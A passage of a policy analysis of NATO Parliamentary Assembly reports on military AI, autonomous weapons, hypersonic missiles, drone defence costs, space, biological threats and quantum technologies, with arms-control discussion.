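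The Assembly went further than NATO on weapons. Neither the 2021 text nor the 2024 summary mentions autonomous weapons or nuclear decisions. The principles require human responsibility, which means that someone must answer for an attack afterwards, as distinct from human control, which means that someone can prevent or change it beforehand. On a literal reading, an armed force could follow all six principles while using a weapon that picks its own targets, if the weapon was lawful and well tested, an officer was accountable for it, and someone could switch it off.

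### Risks the texts name and risks they leave out

| Risk | Resolution 495 | NATO's 2021 strategy | Summary of the 2024 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable systems | "Technical" challenges, in general terms | Testing throughout a system's life | Shared methods and a network of test centres |
| Bias | Private expertise to reduce it | One of the six principles | Data free of unintended bias |
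| Enemy interference | Not mentioned | Security certification and stress tests | Named in a heading, without new measures |
| Escalation of a conflict | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Loss of human control | Nuclear decisions; a convention on autonomous weapons | Ability to switch systems off | Accountability when people and machines work together |

The resolution is weakest on reliability and security. The Assembly asked for risk assessments when armed forces adopt civilian products, but not for testing, which NATO had been promising since 2021. It did not mention attacks on AI systems either. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, lists several kinds: stealing a model, corrupting the data used to train it, fooling its sensors, or cutting the links that carry its data. Protecting against these attacks adds cost and weight, a particular problem for cheap equipment. Interoperability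 could make some of them worse, because if allies train their software on the same data, an opponent who corrupts it can mislead all their armed forces at once.

The resolution also does not mention civilians as possible victims. HCSS's *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law* (2025) cites concerns about protecting civilians in armed conflict among the reasons for doubting that existing rules were adequate for military AI. NATO's lawfulness principle covers civilian protection through the laws of war, but the Assembly referred only to legal and ethical challenges in general.

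Escalation is the most serious omission from all three texts. Suppose two opposing forces each use software that recommends a response to the other's movements. One side moves its air defences as a precaution, the other's software treats this as preparation for an attack, and each reaction sets off another before a commander understands what is happening. The Asser Institute's *DILEMA Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military* calls for rules that take account of how several AI systems affect one another. Testing each system separately, as NATO's principles require, might not reveal a problem that appears only when the systems interact.

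GC REAIM, an international commission on responsible military AI, makes a respectable argument on the other side. It argues that faster analysis can help commanders make informed decisions that prevent escalation, and it expects better accuracy to reduce harm to civilians and attacks on a country's own troops. That could well be true of software that identifies a radar contact as an airliner. The risk falls if commanders use the time they save to check, but it may rise if they fire sooner instead.

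A convention on autonomous weapons would not necessarily cover this kind of software. CEPA's *NATO Must Embrace AI and Autonomous Weapons* distinguishes systems with people "in the loop", who have a great deal of control, "on the loop", who can only abort an action, and "off the loop", who have no control. It puts most of NATO members' current systems in the loop. Country B's officer would also be in the loop, since nothing happens without approval, but approval means little with 12 seconds per target. The Asser Institute similarly considers the phrase "meaningful human control" too simple for the ways people and AI systems influence each other. NATO's Science and Technology Organization published a study of meaningful human control in January 2026, according to GovCon Exec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026).

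### Can NATO lead and hold back?

A weapon that misidentifies targets is bad for the army that uses it as well as for civilians. Testing, traceable decisions and a working off switch make a system more useful, and commanders are more likely to use software they trust. GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* recommends building legal and ethical compliance into a system from the earliest stage of development, which is usually cheaper than rebuilding a finished product.

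Leadership may also bring influence over the rules. CSIS's *Calibrating NATO's Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support* predicts that NATO will become the global test case for combining AI with military operations and set standards for its responsible use. In 2018, a Pentagon official similarly told the committee's delegation that the US military had to be at the forefront of building norms. Countries with no military AI would find it harder to persuade others that a proposed limit is practical.

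The main argument against requiring testing and human approval is that they are slow. Testing takes months, while NATO wants to use generative AI as soon as possible. Human approval takes seconds or minutes, which may be too long against a swarm of drones or a missile. The Assembly's own remarks on China and Russia add to the pressure to loosen these requirements. If rivals have fewer constraints and may ignore international initiatives, a government can conclude that it should accept fewer constraints itself. The Assembly neither drew that conclusion nor explained why governments should reject it.

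I would not expect either side to be right across the board, and the report's own example shows why.

 

In that example, common labels and better testing help both aims. The aims conflict when Country A's drones find 300 targets an hour and checking them carefully means attacking fewer. Governments then have to decide whether to accept a military disadvantage for the sake of restraint. In Resolution 495, the Assembly asked them to "strive for a balance" but did not say which aim should take priority.

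NATO is unlikely to settle the matter with strict rules of its own, because it decides by consensus and most of the weapons belong to its members. Persi Paoli and Afina (2025) note in *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* that countries harmonise their internal controls on military technology only as far as this brings a military advantage, for instance within an alliance. By that logic, NATO countries would readily agree on data formats and test methods, which help their forces fight together, but not on a ban that takes away a useful weapon. The EU has not settled the matter either. *AI's Impact on Multilateral Military Cooperation* points out that the European Commission left military AI out of its 2020 white paper.

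Standards can still give allies some reason to comply if each system must pass a common test before it can connect to the others, because a country that skips the test loses much of the benefit of being in the alliance. Such a test would work better for reliability than for human control, because the same drone might run with or without human approval depending on a software setting.

### A convention on autonomous weapons

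When the Assembly adopted Resolution 495, the main international texts on military AI were voluntary. The United States had developed a Political Declaration on responsible military use of AI and autonomy. The number of states endorsing it grew from 32 to 54, according to *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*. The Seoul summit, one of the international REAIM summits on responsible military AI, produced a Blueprint for Action. China attended the summit but did not endorse the blueprint. Neither the summits nor the declaration is a universal process, according to *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

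A convention would bind the countries that ratified it and could give them a common definition of the weapons it covered. But countries that stayed out would be free to build them, and inspectors would find software harder to check than missiles or warheads. Supporters can reply that a treaty may still influence those countries by making the weapons less acceptable. A voluntary declaration is quicker to agree on and easier for major military powers to accept, largely because they would face milder consequences for breaking it.

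Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN talks in Geneva since 2014. They later asked a group of experts to formulate elements of an instrument, without deciding what kind it should be. The result could be the convention that the Assembly wanted in 2024 or another voluntary text.

The negotiations have also exposed an obstacle within NATO that the Assembly did not address. The United States, the alliance's most powerful member, stands in the way of a convention because it has long preferred non-binding measures to a treaty. Russia, which the Assembly expressed concern about in its resolution along with China, has also resisted binding rules. If the experts do produce a treaty, many national parliaments will have to approve it before their countries can join, and the Assembly's members will then have a vote with more effect than the preamble of a resolution.

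## The reports on hypersonic, uncrewed, space, biological and quantum technologies

The committee has also reported on most of the other technologies on NATO's list, including hypersonic weapons, uncrewed systems, space and biology. The main exception is quantum technologies. In several of these fields, NATO countries already struggle to stop attacks at a reasonable price, so the legislators asked for protection and arms control as well as investment.

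### Hypersonic weapons

Hypersonic weapons fly faster than Mach 5 (five times the speed of sound) and can change course in flight. Some are gliders that a rocket carries up and releases, and others are cruise missiles with engines designed for such speeds. Susan Davis, a US congresswoman who was then general rapporteur, presented a draft report on them in September 2020.

According to the NATO Parliamentary Assembly, Davis illustrated how little time a defender would have by saying that a hypersonic weapon could reach a target 2,000 km away in roughly the time a subsonic one takes to cover 150 km. A subsonic missile flying at 900 km/h covers 150 km in 10 minutes. A weapon would have to average 12,000 km/h, about twice the hypersonic threshold of Mach 5, to cover 2,000 km in that time. At the threshold, about 6,000 km/h, the trip takes 20 minutes. The comparison therefore fits a fast hypersonic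 weapon better than a slow one, although even 20 minutes is far less than the two hours and 13 minutes a subsonic missile would need.

Warning time is shorter than flight time because it starts only when a sensor detects the weapon. A ground radar can't see past the horizon, so warning time depends on the weapon's altitude as well as its speed. By rough geometry, a glider at an altitude of 40 km comes into view about 800 km away and, at 12,000 km/h, arrives four minutes later. A subsonic cruise missile flying 50 metres above the ground comes into view at about 30 km and arrives in two minutes. A single radar may therefore give less warning of the slower missile. But the cruise missile's full flight takes two hours, during which an aircraft or another radar might spot it, while the glider's takes only 10 minutes.

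Manoeuvring further reduces useful warning. An ordinary ballistic missile follows a curve like that of a thrown ball, so a computer can work out where it will land once radar has tracked part of its path. A glider can turn, and three minutes before impact it may still be 600 km away and within reach of several bases or cities. Defenders then know that it is coming but not what to protect. CSIS's *Avangard and Transatlantic Security* treats this manoeuvrability as the real novelty of Russia's Avangard glider. Avangard can reach Mach 20, but gliders are generally slower than the intercontinental missiles Russia has had for decades.

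Davis worried most about attacks on European infrastructure and on parts of NATO's air and missile defences. She also feared that the technology would spread to countries such as Iran and North Korea. She wanted NATO countries to continue their hypersonic programmes, expand them if necessary, and share intelligence, research and designs. NATO's Science and Technology Organization could help with propulsion, materials and guidance. She also wanted NATO to discuss arms control and consider strengthening the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement that limits missile exports. AOFS's *Hypersonic Weapons*, a short summary of the finished report, adds that NATO should evaluate whether an effective defence is technically feasible, since none existed.

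*Hypersonic Weapons on the Front Line* (Shiffer, 2023) reports that by October 2023 Russia had fielded three hypersonic systems, Avangard, Zircon and Kinzhal, and was using Kinzhal against Ukraine. The United States and France had tested early versions of such weapons with limited success. Davis was therefore right about the general trend. However, in May 2023 Ukraine reported shooting down a Kinzhal with a Patriot, a US-made air defence system, and the Pentagon confirmed this. Kinzhal flies much more like an ordinary ballistic missile than Avangard does, so the interception is weak evidence that air defences can stop gliders.

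Analysts still disagree about how much these weapons matter. Two former leaders of the US Air Force and Army say in an Atlantic Council publication that adversaries' "hundreds of hypersonic weapons" amount to a paradigm shift. National Defense University's *Russia’s Hypersonic Weapons* concludes that Russia's systems could cause problems for NATO's planners but are unlikely to change the balance of power fundamentally in the near term. Both views could be right, because a few missiles that get through to radars and airfields could badly damage a defence plan in Europe without affecting the United States' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

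The Atlantic Council's *The imperative for hypersonic strike weapons and counterhypersonic defenses* (2026) repeats Davis's call for joint development but puts more emphasis on getting weapons into service. It recommends fielding the first generation aggressively and designing the next to be affordable in large numbers.

### Uncrewed systems and the price of stopping them

Unlike hypersonic weapons, many uncrewed systems are slow and individually easy to shoot down. In a 2023 report on robotics and autonomous systems, the German legislator Joe Weingarten wrote that these systems would be crucial to future military capabilities but remained difficult to fit into existing forces. Two years later Sven Clement, as acting rapporteur, wrote in the abstract of a report on uncrewed warfare that battlefield tactics were changing rapidly. The committee adopted that report in Ljubljana, and on 13 October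 2025 the plenary adopted Resolution 503 on the same subject.

The resolution in the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *Policy Recommendations Adopted in 2025* (2025) gives the fullest statement of the cost problem. The Assembly compared drone attacks to a "financial and industrial denial-of-service attack" because they use up the defender's money and missiles, much as a digital denial-of-service attack sends a website so many requests that it can't serve anyone else.

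The Assembly gave no prices, so these figures are only illustrative. Suppose an attacker sends 100 drones that cost €20,000 each, and the defender fires one €500,000 interceptor at each. The attack costs €2 million and the defence €50 million. If each drone would otherwise have destroyed a €2 million transformer, the defender is still right to fire, because €50 million of missiles saves €200 million of equipment.

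If an attacker forces the defender to use 100 interceptors every week, a factory's annual output of 600 will last six weeks. More money doesn't help much at that point, because a new production line takes time to build. The attacker can also send drones mainly to empty the launchers before a more dangerous missile arrives.

Given this diagnosis, it is surprising that none of the resolution's eight requests is specifically for cheaper interceptors or other defences against drones. The closest is for structures that can keep up with rapid cycles of measures and countermeasures. The Assembly wanted soldiers to deal directly with developers, factories to increase production quickly, and 3D printers near the front to make parts. It also asked for common standards, uncrewed systems in all allied exercises, and compatibility with civilian air traffic in peacetime.

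Some of these requests are hard to meet together. The Assembly wanted national purchases to fit NATO's defence planning process, which runs in cycles of several years, but drone designs in Ukraine may be out of date within months. Governments could use the planning process to set tasks and quantities, and choose the model later. Similarly, standardising only how drones exchange data, rather than the whole drone, would let designers keep changing the rest of the aircraft quickly.

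The Assembly praised Ukraine's online marketplace for military technology, through which soldiers order what they need. On 5 November 2026, NATO launched its own marketplace to speed up the purchase of counter-drone technologies (NATO, 2026). The marketplace is part of Drone Edge, an initiative that began in Ankara in July. NATO may have taken the idea directly from Ukraine rather than from the Assembly.

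Zan Mahnic of Slovenia was due to cover the missing subject, directed energy weapons such as lasers, in a special report in 2026. In his abstract in the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *Looking ahead to 2026*, he writes that drones have made it "cheap to attack and expensive to defend" and that current responses are unsustainable in the long run.

A laser uses electricity instead of a missile, so each shot costs little. The European Policy Centre's *Directed Energy Weapons and the Future of European Defence* (2025) recommends these weapons for that reason and for their speed. But the price per shot excludes the price of the weapon. If a laser costs €20 million and replaces the €500,000 interceptors in the earlier example, it pays for itself after shooting down 40 drones, ignoring crew and maintenance. A laser protects only the area around it, so a country might need 50 to cover its main bases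 and power stations. These would cost €1 billion, which the country would recover only after shooting down 2,000 drones.

Lasers also have to hold their beam on a target for a few seconds, and fog or rain weakens the beam. Microwave weapons can disable several drones at once, usually at short range. Particle-beam weapons are decades from being feasible because of their size and power needs, according to the European Policy Centre (2025). Most countries will therefore still need guns, jammers and missiles.

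Mahnic promised particular attention to allies that may not be developing directed energy weapons themselves. These allies would have to decide whom to buy from, which sites to protect first, and whether to share systems with neighbours. It is unclear whether the committee adopted his report or the other two 2026 reports in Berlin. Арсовски (2026), in *Делегацијата на Собранието со улество на ПС на НАТО*, reported that the Assembly's committees adopted several draft reports at the November session and that the plenary passed five resolutions, but did not name the reports.

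### Space

Armed forces use satellites to navigate, communicate, watch opponents and detect missile launches. An opponent could jam, blind, hack or destroy the satellites, leaving those forces without services they rely on. The committee debated new security threats in space at the Assembly's spring session in May 2021, according to Nusrat Ghani (2021), and produced a report on space that year. The Assembly's online list of the committee's reports omits it, so its recommendations are harder to trace than those on other subjects.

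At their Brussels summit on 14 June 2021, between the spring debate and the autumn session, NATO's leaders extended collective defence to attacks in space, as Seradata's *NATO extends protection to space* (2021) reported. The North Atlantic Council would decide case by case whether to treat such an attack as one on the whole alliance. C4ISRNET's *New NATO policy positions the alliance as a broker, not an owner* describes NATO's role as coordinating what its members have, and NATO does not plan to run a space fleet of its own. The alliance's resilience in space therefore depends heavily on how well individual countries and companies protect their systems.

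In May 2025, the full NATO Parliamentary Assembly adopted Declaration 496, which asked leaders to treat space infrastructure and its supply chains as critical infrastructure, the category governments use for services such as electricity, and to apply lessons from other sectors. In February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe without affecting the satellite itself. Rules that covered only equipment in orbit would not have applied to that attack, so governments would need to include ground stations, modems and software.

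### Biological threats and synthetic biology

The committee has published two main reports on biology since 2017. In the abstract of the first, *Biological Threats*, Clement (2021) argued that recent advances held great promise against deliberate attacks and natural pandemics, but were also making it easier to develop sophisticated biological weapons, particularly in combination with other new technologies. He examined whether terrorists and other non-state groups could acquire such weapons.

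Clement wanted parliamentarians to raise awareness of biodefence, press national authorities to check that their capabilities were sufficient, and support a stronger Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention. He also stressed what armed forces contribute in a biological emergency and warned against cutting defence spending.

The convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspection system. Inspections would be difficult anyway, because laboratories can use much of the same equipment to make vaccines or weapons. The convention also binds states, and applies to terrorists only through national laws. Against the threat that concerned Clement, measures such as checking who orders dangerous DNA sequences may therefore do more than a better treaty. Biodefence is also useful without an attack, because disease surveillance and stocks of protective equipment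 help in natural outbreaks.

Weingarten wrote the second report, on synthetic biology, in 2024. He defined the field as applying engineering principles to biology, which makes it possible to modify existing organisms and create new ones. In the title, he urged NATO to "embrace the promise and avoid the perils" of the technology, which is close to NATO's position.

NATO released its strategy on biotechnology and human enhancement on 12 April 2024, according to NSCEB (2024), a US commission on biotechnology that thought the strategy dealt openly with security and responsible use. NATO hopes to use biological sensors with AI to detect chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It also wants to make more materials with engineered organisms, so that its members depend less on rivals for supplies. This second use may matter more in the near term because it addresses an existing weakness.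 It will help only if the new processes can compete on price and volume and their ingredients don't come from the same rivals.

### Quantum technologies

Quantum technologies were among NATO's seven original priorities, but the committee does not seem to have devoted a full report to them. No title on the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's list for 2017 to 2025 mentions them, and neither does the 2026 programme. This evidence is strong but not conclusive, because the list is incomplete.

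The subject comes up in passing, as in Fridbertsson's abstract on semiconductors and Ghani's draft on resilience. The Deutscher Bundestag also recorded a May 2021 discussion of China elsewhere in the Assembly, which included a warning about China's efforts to bring quantum computers and other new technologies into its armed forces.

Quantum sensors could let ships and aircraft navigate without satellite signals, and a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break much of the encryption now in use. Parliaments have reason to act before such a computer exists, because an opponent can steal encrypted files today and read them later. If a ministry needs eight years to replace its encryption and its files must stay secret for 15 years, a file encrypted the old way at the end of the eighth year must stay secret until year 23. If an opponent has a suitable computer before then, some secrets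 will come out too early. Legislators could ask about a ministry's timetable without knowing much physics, so the gap in the committee's work is a little surprising.

### Investment, protection and arms control

The texts differ most in what they say about limits:

| Subject | Investment and adoption | Defence and resilience | Arms control and exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypersonic weapons, 2020 | Continue allied programmes and expand them if necessary | Evaluate whether a defence is feasible | Discuss arms control; strengthen missile export limits |
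| Uncrewed systems, 2025 | Develop and produce systems faster | Common standards and joint exercises | No new limits; fewer barriers to defence trade among allies |
| Directed energy, 2026 abstract | Advice for allies without programmes of their own | Cheaper defence against drones | None announced |
| Space, 2025 declaration | Strengthen allied capabilities | Treat space systems as critical infrastructure | None |
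| Biological threats, 2021 | Better resources for biodefence | Preparedness and public awareness | Strengthen the biological weapons convention |

National parliaments can do much of what the middle column asks on their own, but arms control needs the agreement of rivals. Russia belongs to the Missile Technology Control Regime, whose members decide by consensus, so it can block the stronger rules that Davis wanted. China is not a member. The regime might still slow the spread of hypersonic technology to Iran or North Korea, but it was unlikely to restrain Russia and China, the two countries that worried Davis most.

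The committee has supported arms control alongside military strength. In Resolution 472, which the committee presented in October 2021, the NATO Parliamentary Assembly (2021) asked governments to maintain a nuclear deterrent that could adapt to rapid technological change, to strengthen the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and to keep up pressure on Russia to respect existing agreements.

The requests on trade are compatible as long as governments distinguish between buyers. They can make it easier to sell drones to allies and Ukraine while restricting missile technology for others. Distinguishing between buyers is harder with drones than with hypersonic missiles because many drone parts are ordinary commercial products, but Resolution 503 contains no request to control such parts. It also does not mention the convention on autonomous weapons that the Assembly had supported less than a year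 earlier, although many of the weapons such a convention might cover would be uncrewed.
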